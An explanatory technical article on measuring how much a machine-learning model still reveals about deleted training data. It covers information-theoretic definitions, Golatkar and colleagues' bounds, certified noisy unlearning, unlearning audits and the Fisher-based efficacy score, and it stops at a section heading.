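# Measuring how much a model reveals about deleted training data: information-theoretic definitions and the access they require

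## What does it mean for a model to reveal deleted training data?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a machine-learning model after training. Much of the demand for it comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", but deleting someone's files does not change a model already trained on them. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, still depend on those files. Retraining from scratch without the files would remove that dependence, but it is prohibitively expensive for large models. Researchers have therefore developed procedures that alter the existing model with less computation, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how much the altered model still reveals about the deleted data. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty,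 provides a way to express that amount as a number.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained a small network to recognise the faces of ten celebrities, then tried to remove the influence of 100 training photographs of one of them. Those 100 photographs are the forget set. The retain set is every other training photograph, including the remaining ones of that celebrity. The original model is the network trained on all the photographs, and the unlearned model is the result of applying a removal procedure to it. The retrained reference is a network trained from scratch, by the same method, on the retain set alone.

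The original model made no errors on the 100 photographs. The retrained reference made errors on 15.3% of them, so it still named the celebrity correctly in almost 85 photographs out of 100 that it had never seen, having learned the face from the other pictures. The researchers also tried simply cutting the celebrity's name out of the network's final layer. That produced 100% error, which looks like very thorough forgetting and is in fact nothing like the behaviour of a network that never had the 100 photographs. (When they deleted every picture of a celebrity, the retrained reference did reach 100% error. The same score can be right for one request and wrong for another.)

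### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two training runs on identical data end in somewhat different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the photographs depend on a random seed. The retrained reference is therefore a distribution over possible networks, and formal definitions compare distributions. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as exact when the procedure yields the same distribution of models as retraining on the retain set, and as approximate when a chosen distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance.

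A popular way to set the tolerance uses two numbers, ε and δ, from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and vice versa. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely after one procedure than after the other.

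Exact unlearning does not always require retraining the whole model. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes SISA, a scheme that confines each record's influence to one shard of the data, so deleting a record requires retraining only the part of the system that learned from that shard. But the model's owner has to build the system that way from the start, and Yoon and colleagues judge that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. Measurement matters because most methods in use are approximate, and many come with no guarantee.

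### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a quantity before anyone has observed anything related to it. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it equals

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. If a photograph is equally likely to show any of ten celebrities, its label has an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Shannon explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that the base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives bits, and base $e$ gives natural units, now called nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the label's entropy is 2.30 nats.

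Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a certain photograph goes into the training set. Before looking at the model, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Now the observer runs a membership inference test, which guesses from the model whether the photograph was in the training data. If the test is right 90% of the time in both cases, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so its answer carries 0.53 bits. A test that is right 60% of the time carries just 0.03 bits, and one that is right half the time carries none.

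KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. For the face classifier, suppose we pick one of the 100 forgotten photographs at random and check only whether the network names it correctly. The original model always does, and the retrained reference does with probability 0.847, so the divergence of the original from the reference is $\log_2(1/0.847)$, or 0.24 bits. The network with the name cut out never does, so its divergence from the reference is $\log_2(1/0.153)$, or 2.71 bits. By this crude measure, the seemingly thorough method made the divergence about eleven times as large. The order of the two distributions also matters. The divergence of the reference from the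 original model is infinite, because the reference makes errors that the original never makes.

Mutual information is the average KL divergence between an observer's beliefs after seeing $Y$ and their beliefs before. This relation lets researchers turn a comparison with the retrained reference into an upper limit on leaked information. However, mutual information is defined for random quantities, while a company has one forget set and one model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore treat the forget set as a random draw and the weights as one outcome of a random training process.

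### Why the standard is not zero

Golatkar and colleagues count only the residual information, which is the information the model gives about the forget set beyond what the retain set would have given anyway. Requiring the model to hold no information about the forget set would be simpler, but people can infer a good deal about deleted data without ever having had it. For example, if the training data is a set of face images, anyone can tell without looking at the model that the deleted ones probably showed two eyes.

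Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state the same requirement in terms of knowledge. If a retrained model would classify a forgotten example correctly because it generalises from similar ones, then the unlearned model should too. How much must be removed depends on the example. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" leaves a large trace, since no model would give that answer without having trained on that picture. They would call this goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for this same goal. The two groups disagree about the name, but both use retraining as the comparison when specified records are deleted.

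How much the retain set can supply is itself a question about mutual information, and Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, treat it as one. Write $U$ for the deleted records and $R$ for the retained ones. Suppose a system keeps only part of its training data, chosen without regard to who will later ask for deletion, and let $R'$ be the retained records within that part. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the retained data carry about the deleted data into two terms:

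$$I(U;R) = I(U;R') + I(U;\, R \setminus R' \mid R').$$

The last term is the information the discarded records would add for someone who already has $R'$. It cannot be negative, so $R'$ reveals no more about the deleted records than $R$ does. Lu and colleagues use this theorem to argue for storing less. The quantity on the left matters more here because it need not be zero. They point out that retraining makes sense as a privacy goal only under the unstated assumption that this quantity is small.

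Retained data sometimes carries substantial information about deleted data. Suppose a deleted photograph is equally likely to show its subject with or without glasses, and a retained photograph from the same afternoon matches it nine times in ten. The retained photograph then carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the subject wore glasses in the deleted one. An exact copy would carry the full bit, and copies do remain in training sets, a problem that *Data Duplication* (2025) examines.

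Experiments show that a model retrained without a record can still predict it from related records. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, built synthetic datasets in which records came in families of close relatives. They deleted one record, retrained, and measured the retrained model's error on it. The median error was 0.326 on their normalised scale when the deleted record had no relatives, and 0.041 when one relative remained in the data. Language models behave similarly. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that the original model revealed the target facts in 98.25% of direct queries. A model that had never trained on those authors still did so in 23.75%, apparently because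 the invented authors resemble one another. Four unlearning methods based on fine-tuning scored between 0% and 8.5%, so a standard of zero would rate all four better than a model that never had the data.

For this reason, the same paper argues for abandoning the retrained reference and making leakage as low as possible. Lu and colleagues object instead that the usual standard is too strict, since it protects against an attacker who knows all the retained data. They describe a company that trains on a small random sample of its records, discards the rest, and answers a deletion request by retraining on what is left of the sample. This fails the usual definition, because a fresh run would have drawn a new sample of full size, yet neither the new model nor the stored records reveal anything about the deleted ones. Both objections have merit. The retrained reference isolates what training on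 particular records left behind, which is the right thing to measure when someone withdraws those records. It offers little to a person who wants a fact about themselves removed if other people's data reveal that fact.

### Weights, internal features and outputs

Residual information can remain in the model's weights, its internal features (the numbers the network computes at its intermediate layers for a given input), and its outputs. Someone with white-box access can inspect all three, along with the gradients, which show how the model's error would change with each weight. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs, as a customer does through a web interface.

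The data processing inequality orders these places by how much information they can contain. If $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, so processing $Y$ cannot add information about $X$. The forget set affects a model's answers only through its weights, so for any fixed list of queries, the answers contain no more information about the forget set than the weights do. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, write this as a chain: what an attacker recovers from the outputs is at most what the outputs contain, which is at most what the weights contain. Internal features fit between the weights and the outputs, but the later layers that turn features into outputs also have trained weights, so the outputs are limited by the features and those later weights together.

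The inequality also applies to the retrained reference. That network is related to the deleted photographs only through the retained ones, so it holds at most $I(U;R)$ about them, which is 0.53 bits in the glasses example. Similarly, applying the same operation to two models cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions, so an unlearned model's outputs are never further from the reference's outputs than its weights are from the reference's weights. The difference between two mutual informations, however, can increase. An unlearned model and its reference might each hold 5 bits in their weights, a difference of zero, while their outputs reveal 3 bits and 1 bit, a difference of 2 bits.

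If an auditor can show that a model's weights contain little information about the deleted data, then customers can't extract much by querying the model either. Testing only the outputs is weaker evidence, because the weights may still contain information that the outputs don't reveal. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a deliberately shallow method that freezes every layer of an image classifier except the last, then retrains that layer to copy the original model's outputs with one class masked out. The method took 6.2 seconds and beat five published unlearning methods on a membership inference test, even though the model's internal features were exactly the same as before.

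White-box figures, by contrast, can overstate what a model reveals. Many different settings of a large network's weights produce the same outputs, and *Forgetting Outside the Box* notes that the forget set may influence which of them training arrives at. This leaves information in the weights that anyone who holds them can access, but that may not affect the model's behavior. The inequality also counts all the information present, however hard it is to extract. Golatkar and colleagues concede that this means guarding against an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could simulate every possible training run. An auditor with the same weights and an ordinary computing budget may find far less.

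## How much information about the deleted data can the weights hold?

Everything an attacker computes from a model depends on its weights, so a limit on how much the weights reveal about the deleted data applies to every attack. Golatkar and colleagues introduced this way of measuring residual information alongside their experiments with celebrity faces.

### The definition and its certificate

Their definition treats an attack as a readout function $f$, meaning any calculation that takes the weights $w$ and returns something of interest. It might return the network's error on one photograph, or a guess about whether that photograph was in the training data. The removal procedure is another function, $S$, which changes the weights. With $U$ for the forget set and $R$ for the retain set, the procedure removes everything that $f$ could reveal if

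$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid R \cup U)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid R)\big) = 0$$

for some function $S_0$ that does not depend on $U$. On the left, someone trains on all the data and then applies $S$. On the right, someone trains on the retain set alone and then applies $S_0$. Golatkar and colleagues call $S_0$ a certificate of forgetting, because it demonstrates that a person who never had the forget set could have produced the same readouts with the same probabilities.

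Without the restriction on $S_0$, a company could satisfy the condition without removing anything. It could leave the original model unchanged and choose an $S_0$ that ignores its input and trains a new network on all the data, including the forget set. The two distributions would then match, and the divergence would be zero.

A procedure can also satisfy the condition by making the model useless. If $S$ and $S_0$ both set every weight to zero, the readouts match. Golatkar and colleagues therefore look for the procedure that minimises what they call the forgetting Lagrangian, which is the model's expected loss on the retain set plus a constant $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. A larger $\lambda$ leads to more forgetting but also more errors. In *A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization*, Jose and Simeone later derived the same sum from PAC-Bayesian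 theory, which bounds a model's loss on new data.

### From divergence to mutual information

A divergence from a reference is not yet a statement about what an attacker learns. To make the connection, Golatkar and colleagues hold the retain set fixed and treat the forget set as a random draw. Let $Y$ be any attribute that depends on the forget set, such as whether the person in a deleted photograph wore glasses. Then

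$$I(Y; f(S(w))) \le \mathbb{E}_{U}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w)) \mid R \cup U)\,\|\,P(f(S_0(w)) \mid R)\big)\big].$$

The proof is short. $Y$ affects the readout only through $U$, so by the data processing inequality the readout contains no more information about $Y$ than about $U$. Write $P_U$ for the distribution of readouts after the deletion of a particular forget set, $\bar P$ for the average of $P_U$ over all the forget sets that might have come up, and $Q$ for the certificate's distribution. The information about $U$ is

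$$\mathbb{E}_U[\mathrm{KL}(P_U \,\|\, \bar P)] = \mathbb{E}_U[\mathrm{KL}(P_U \,\|\, Q)] - \mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, Q),$$

and dropping the last term, which is never negative, gives the bound. The equality holds because $Q$ is the same whatever the forget set was, which is another reason why $S_0$ must not depend on $U$.

The dropped term can be large. For example, a procedure might leave the same unusual mark on the weights no matter what it deletes, which puts its output far from the reference in KL divergence. The mark reveals that a deletion took place, but not which data were deleted. A large divergence therefore doesn't show how much information about the deleted data remains, although a small one proves that little does.

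No readout function $f$ can increase a KL divergence, so an upper bound on the divergence between the weights also holds for the output of every $f$. An auditor can therefore use this bound without knowing which readout an attacker will use, even if the attack has not been invented yet. Golatkar and colleagues state the result as a lemma.

### Fixing the seed and adding noise

For a deep network, nobody can write down the distribution of weights that training produces over all random seeds. Golatkar and colleagues get around this by comparing networks in pairs. They train one network on all the data and another on the retain set with the same seed $\epsilon$, compute the divergence within the pair, and average over seeds. The result can only overestimate the quantity they want:

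$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid R \cup U)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid R)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w) \mid R \cup U, \epsilon)\,\|\,P(S_0(w) \mid R, \epsilon)\big)\big].$$

With the seed fixed, however, training is deterministic, so each distribution is a single point, and the divergence between two different points is infinite. The removal procedure therefore has to supply randomness, most simply by adding noise to the weights. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) had already proposed using noise to control how much information a network's weights contain about its training data, from all of it to none.

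Let the procedure apply some deterministic correction $h$ to the original weights $w$ and then add Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The certificate adds noise with the same covariance to the retrained weights $w'$. The bound becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[(h(w)-w')^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(w)-w')\big],$$

which is half the squared distance between the corrected weights and the retrained ones, measured in units of the noise. A company can reduce it by finding a better correction, or by adding more noise in the directions where the two sets of weights differ.

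Suppose a model's only weight is the mean of 100 numbers, and the number to forget lies 5 away from the mean of the other 99. Deleting it shifts the mean by 5/100, or 0.05. If the mean is left uncorrected and noise of standard deviation 0.05 is added, the divergence is $0.05^2/(2 \times 0.05^2) = 0.5$ nats. Noise of standard deviation 0.5 reduces the divergence to 0.005 nats, but the published mean is then typically wrong by about 0.5, ten times the shift the noise was meant to hide.

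For a mean, a better method is to subtract the deleted number from the total and divide by 99. This gives exactly the retrained value, so the divergence is zero with any amount of noise. Golatkar and colleagues derive a similar correction for networks whose loss is a quadratic function of the weights. But for deep networks, the approximation they could feasibly compute was too poor to use, so they only added noise.

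Fixing the seed can also make the bound much too pessimistic. Suppose training returned the mean plus a random error with standard deviation 0.5, determined by the seed. For an attacker who does not know the seed, that error already hides the deletion, and with scrubbing noise of 0.05 the true divergence is about 0.005 nats. The fixed-seed bound, which describes an attacker who knows the seed, is still 0.5 nats, a hundred times as much.

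### What an attacker gains from half a nat

Suppose an attacker sees one published mean and must decide whether the deleted number was ever in the data. The attacker's advantage is the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always answering correctly.

If the two possible distributions are Gaussians of equal width whose centres lie $r$ standard deviations apart, the attacker's best strategy is to pick the nearer centre. The advantage is then $2\Phi(r/2) - 1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of this formula for its guarantees. With noise of 0.05, the centres are one standard deviation apart and the advantage is 0.38. With noise of 0.5, the advantage is 0.04. If both cases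 are equally likely beforehand, the attacker is right 69% of the time at noise 0.05 and 52% of the time at noise 0.5.

The exact formula requires both distributions to be Gaussian. For any pair of distributions, Pinsker's inequality bounds the advantage by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with the divergence in nats. For the two noise levels, this bound is 0.5 and 0.05, slightly above the exact values. It is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because the bound is then at least 1 and the advantage can never exceed 1.

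### Bounds in the thousands of nats

Golatkar and colleagues tested the approach on faces and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They deleted either 100 images of one class or the whole class. One of their methods, Fisher forgetting, adds more noise to weights that matter little for the retained data. The other, variational forgetting, searches for the most noise the network can take without a large increase in its loss. They compared these with four simpler treatments:

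- fine-tuning on the retain set
- training in reverse on the forget set, so that the loss on it rises
- fine-tuning with random labels on the forget set
- cutting the class out of the final layer

None of the four simpler treatments adds noise to the weights, so none comes with a bound on the information left in them. To compare all the methods, the researchers trained each treated network again on the full dataset and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until its loss fell below a fixed threshold. Networks given any of the four simpler treatments relearned the forget set quickly, which suggests that the information had stayed in the weights. The networks with added noise took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the images. Random labels also left the network so abnormally unsure about the deleted images that an attacker might find those images more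 easily than before.

The bounds for the two noise methods, in thousands of nats, were as follows. All-CNN and ResNet are two designs of image-recognition network.

| Forget set | All-CNN, Fisher | All-CNN, variational | ResNet, Fisher | ResNet, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs of a celebrity | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| All photographs of a celebrity | 13.2 | 12.0 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
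| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 33.4 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 29.8 |
| A whole CIFAR-10 class | 458.1 | 371.5 | 235.4 | 234.8 |

A yes-or-no answer contains at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, so telling an attacker whether each of 100 images was in the training set takes at most 69 nats. The bound for 100 CIFAR-10 images with Fisher noise is 33,400 nats, and even the lowest figure in the table is almost 40 times as large as 69 nats. With 33,400 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 129 on the attacker's advantage. The advantage cannot exceed 1, so this bound does not limit it.

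A network within the bound cannot hold full copies of all 100 deleted images unless they compress about fiftyfold. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each, about 17,000 nats uncompressed, so the 100 images total 1.7 million nats. The network could still reveal who was in the data, what the labels were, and roughly what many of the images looked like.

Such large figures are not evidence that the networks leaked that much, because the formula adds up a small contribution from every weight. In a network with a million weights, shifting each by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation adds up to 5,000 nats. More noise would lower the total, which is inversely proportional to the square of the noise's strength. Getting from 33,400 nats down to 2 would therefore require noise about 129 times as strong, and the original noise had already raised the network's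 test error on CIFAR-10 from 14.4% to 19.8%.

The figures have two further problems. The proposition calls for an average over seeds, but the researchers computed the bound from a single seed, and the reported spread is wide (33.4 ± 16.7 thousand nats for the 100 CIFAR-10 images). They also needed the retrained network to compute the bound, and unlearning is supposed to make that network unnecessary.

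The method did far better on a simple classifier with few weights. The researchers trained the classifier 100 times with different seeds and estimated the distributions directly, without the fixed-seed bound. After scrubbing, less than 1 nat of information about the deleted cluster of points remained. The definition works when researchers can estimate the distributions it compares, which nobody could do for deep networks.

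### One set of weights

A more basic objection is that nothing is random in the one file of weights an auditor holds, so the auditor can't calculate a divergence from that file alone. If one company adds noise to a mean and publishes 12.37, and another publishes 12.37 without adding noise, the numbers are identical but only the first comes with a guarantee.

Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and refer to a reply by Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*. That paper measures information as the length of a description. Before seeing the data, the analyst picks a distribution $P$ over weights. After seeing the data, the analyst picks another, $Q$, centred for example on the trained weights with some spread around them. The $Q$ that counts is the one that minimises

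$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[L(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the training set and $\beta$ sets how much accuracy to trade for a shorter description. The information in the weights is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ at that minimum. If a weight can change a lot without affecting the loss, $Q$ can be wide in that direction, and the weight costs few nats to describe.

This gives a number for a single trained network and a single dataset, which Shannon's mutual information cannot do. But the number depends on the analyst's choice of $P$ and $Q$, which Achille and colleagues compare to a choice of units. Two auditors can therefore compare their results only if they agreed on $P$ and $Q$ beforehand. Some choices lead to Fisher information, which an analyst can compute from one network.

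The objection weakens some parts of the theory more than others. When a procedure adds Gaussian noise, the noise is random and its distribution is known, so the divergence for a particular forget set is well defined. Mutual information also requires treating the forget set as a random draw, although the company received one specific request. In both cases, the guarantee applies to the procedure that produced the weights. Somebody has to vouch for what the company did, because it can't be determined from the weights alone.

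Shannon information assumes an attacker with unlimited power. Golatkar and colleagues suggest measuring forgetting against a realistic set of readout functions instead, but leave this for future research.

### Guarantees for every outcome

Because KL divergence is an average, it can be small even when a rare outcome reveals that the deleted data was used. Suppose a procedure leaves a trace in the weights one time in 100, and retraining would produce that trace $e^{30}$ times less often. The divergence is 0.29 nats, less than that of the mean with the smaller noise, but an attacker who finds the trace is practically certain that the data had been in the training set. The divergence in the opposite direction, with the reference first, is just 0.01 nats.

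The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ condition must hold for every set of possible models, not just on average. With $\delta$ at 0.00001, the procedure with the rare trace could not satisfy it with an $\varepsilon$ below about 30. Koloskova and colleagues state the condition using a certifying algorithm that sees only the retain set and has the same function as Golatkar and colleagues' $S_0$. In most cases they use the unlearning procedure, applied to a retrained model, as this algorithm. So the unlearned model is again compared to a retrained model with noise added, and it can pass while performing poorly.

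If $\delta$ is zero, no outcome's log-ratio exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ nats. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right up to 73% of the time. If $\delta$ is above zero, the condition doesn't limit the KL divergence, because the ratio can be infinite for outcomes whose total probability is at most $\delta$. For the mean of 100 numbers with $\delta$ at 0.00001, the exact Gaussian formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 with the smaller noise and 0.34 with the larger.

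Rényi divergence connects the two approaches. For an order $\alpha$ greater than 1 it is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)^{\alpha-1},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of outcome $i$ under $P$ and $Q$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and as $\alpha$ grows, the outcomes with the largest ratios count for more and more. A Rényi limit of $\varepsilon_R$ at order $\alpha$ implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning with $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_R + \log(1/\delta)/(\alpha - 1)$, a conversion that *The Unseen Threat* (2026) sets out next to both definitions. For two Gaussians of equal width, the divergence is simply $\alpha$ times the KL divergence. With the best choice of $\alpha$, the conversion gives an $\varepsilon$ of 5.3 and 0.48 for the two noise levels, somewhat worse than the exact values. Researchers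 accept the loss because Rényi limits are much easier to track over many steps of training.

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, define Rényi unlearning by the larger of the divergences in the two directions. A limit in one direction cannot control both an attacker's false alarms and misses, as the rare-trace example suggests. They prove that if a company trains with noisy gradient descent and then continues on the retained data, the divergence shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The theory covers deep networks in principle, but it relies on constants that nobody can determine for such networks, so they ran their experiments on logistic regression.

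### Certified unlearning in practice

Koloskova and colleagues removed the need for such constants. Their method first shrinks the weights if they exceed a set size, which limits how far apart the original and retrained models can start. It then trains on the retained data for fewer than 100 steps, limiting the size of each update and adding Gaussian noise. These steps don't use the forget set, so they can't add information about it, and the noise gradually makes it harder to tell which starting point the weights came from. Ordinary fine-tuning then restores the lost performance.

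In one run on CIFAR-10, 30 noisy steps reduced the network's accuracy to almost nothing, but it recovered faster than a new network would have learned. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 and a tenth of the data deleted, a network of 20,000 weights regained 40% accuracy in 10 epochs and 50% in 23, while retraining took 18 and 30. On a larger network, the researchers unlearned only three new layers on top of a part trained on public data. The advantage over retraining was smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at 32 epochs against 34. The researchers name the number of weights as the main obstacle.

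*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that noisy fine-tuning cut a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and that 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $d$ weights moves the weights a total distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With four million weights, that is $2{,}000\sigma$, far larger than the updates meant to preserve the network's performance. The paper's remedy divides the space of weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time, so that the network can adjust in between.

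Dolgova and Stich also argue that a guarantee covering every possible starting point is too strict. If noisy fine-tuning gave nearly the same result from any start, it would give nearly the same result from random weights. A method that produced a good model in few steps could then train one from scratch just as quickly, so it would be no faster than retraining. They replace the worst case with the distance between an original model and one retrained with the same seed, which also appears in Golatkar and colleagues' Gaussian bound. They estimate this distance from ten pairs of training runs. After the deletion of one CIFAR-10 class, their method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. But the guarantee now depends on the estimated distance, so if the real distance is larger, the true $\varepsilon$ is larger as well.

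*Descend or Rewind?* (2025) proves the guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, whether the company continues from the final weights or goes back to an earlier checkpoint. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) again uses Gaussian noise to provide them when the company no longer has the original training data.

A proof of this kind covers an algorithm, but its implementation can still have mistakes. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) therefore tests the guarantee with an attack. Each run trains on the retain set plus a random half of a pool of candidate batches, then unlearns those batches. The auditor sees the unlearned model, knows the initial weights and the order of the data, and guesses which batches were included in training. It may abstain when unsure. If it is right more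 often than a given $\varepsilon$ permits, the true $\varepsilon$ must be higher.

For certified methods, including a variant of Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning, the audit found only very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$. For uncertified methods the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60, and plain fine-tuning on the retained data was among those that did badly. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 permits a probability ratio of about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is practically no protection. A low result is weaker evidence than a high one, since a better attack might raise it, and the test assumes a $\delta$ of zero. Still, the audit, which measures what an attack achieves instead of adding up differences between weights, separates the methods much more sharply than the bounds of Golatkar and colleagues could.

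### A definition without a retrained model

All these definitions compare the unlearned model with one trained on the retain set. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that an auditor cannot check closeness to a model that nobody has trained. They propose marginal unlearning, which concerns only what the forget set adds to the retain set. Let the binary variable $Z$ indicate whether the forget set is present alongside the retain set, and let $\hat Y$ be the model's output. Marginal unlearning requires $I(\hat Y; Z)$ to be small.

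Because $Z$ has two values, this quantity can never exceed 0.69 nats, and it stays finite where a one-way KL divergence would be infinite. It also limits how often an attacker can guess $Z$ correctly. If $Z$ is equally likely to take either value, any amount below 0.69 nats rules out perfect guessing, and an output that contains 0.02 nats about $Z$ lets nobody guess correctly more than 60% of the time.

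*Forgetting-MarI* applies the idea to language models. The aim is to remove only the forget set's unique contribution and keep whatever the retained data also supports. Because the definition limits what the outputs reveal, it no longer protects against every readout of the weights. Jeon and colleagues' experiment with a retrained final layer showed how much information can remain in the model even when its outputs look clean.

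## Can Fisher information score the leakage from a single model?

The bounds on information in the weights require either a retrained reference model or a proof about the procedure that produced the model. An auditor who holds one finished model and the deleted records may have neither, but can still compute gradients. This drew researchers to Fisher information, and they built three leakage measures around it in 2021 and 2022. An auditor can calculate only one of them, the efficacy score, from a single model, and it is a poor guide to leakage.

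### The Fisher information matrix

Suppose a classifier with weights $\theta$ gives label $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for input $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ lists how fast the log-probability of that label changes as each weight changes. The Fisher information matrix averages products of these gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions:

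$$F(\theta) = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x_n)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x_n)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x_n)^T\big].$$

A large diagonal entry means that a small change in the corresponding weight would noticeably change the predictions for these inputs. If the weights change by a small vector $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T F \delta$ nats. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, reduces the matrix to a single number.

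The description-length measure of Achille and colleagues reduces to Fisher information when its two distributions are Gaussian, which is one reason to connect this sensitivity with information. But that measure covers everything the network learned from its training set, whereas an auditor wants to know about a few deleted records.

### The efficacy score

Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, compute the trace on the forget set $U$ alone and take its reciprocal:

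$$\text{efficacy}(\theta; U) = \frac{1}{i(\theta;U)}, \qquad i(\theta; U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(x,y)\in U} \big\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big\|^2.$$

Despite the name, a lower efficacy score means better forgetting. A score of zero would mean complete forgetting, and a trace of zero gives an infinite score. Becker and Liebig also prove an upper bound on the score that takes less compute, because it needs one gradient of the average loss instead of one gradient per record.

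They describe the trace both as how much information the weights carry about the data and as how uncertain the model is about the data. Forgetting should lower the information and raise the uncertainty, so the trace cannot measure both. The score is based on the uncertainty interpretation, in which a large gradient is a sign of forgetting.

The gradient for a record that the model has memorised perfectly is almost zero, so anyone who treated the trace as a measure of information would conclude that the model had forgotten the record. A small logistic regression shows what the efficacy score does instead.

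Suppose the model labels pictures "cat" or "chair". It trains on 100 ordinary cat pictures, each with a single feature of value 1, and on one cat picture mislabelled "chair". The mislabelled picture has the same feature plus a second feature of value 1, a scratch, that no other picture has. Training minimises the total log loss plus 0.0005 times the squared length of the weight vector. The trained model has a weight of 8.46 on the cat feature and −12.80 on the scratch, and it labels the mislabelled picture "chair" with probability 0.987. Retraining without that picture sets the scratch weight to zero, and the probability falls to 0.00009.

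In logistic regression, a record's squared gradient is $(1-p)^2\|x\|^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label. For the mislabelled picture this is 0.00033 in the original model, so its efficacy score is about 3,050, compared with 0.5 after retraining. The score therefore does not make this memorised record look forgotten, and it would rise further if the model fitted the record more closely.

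Each ordinary picture scores 22.1 million in the original model, and still scores 21.7 million if the company deletes it and retrains on everything else. By this measure, a model that was not trained on an ordinary picture reveals about 7,000 times as much about it as the original model reveals about the picture it memorised. The problem is that the formula measures how confidently the model predicts the recorded label, whether or not that confidence comes from training on the picture.

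A model with both weights at zero contains no information about any picture. Yet the mislabelled picture has a score of 2 in that model, four times its score in the retrained reference. An unlearning method that erases more can therefore get a worse score.

### Which Fisher matrix?

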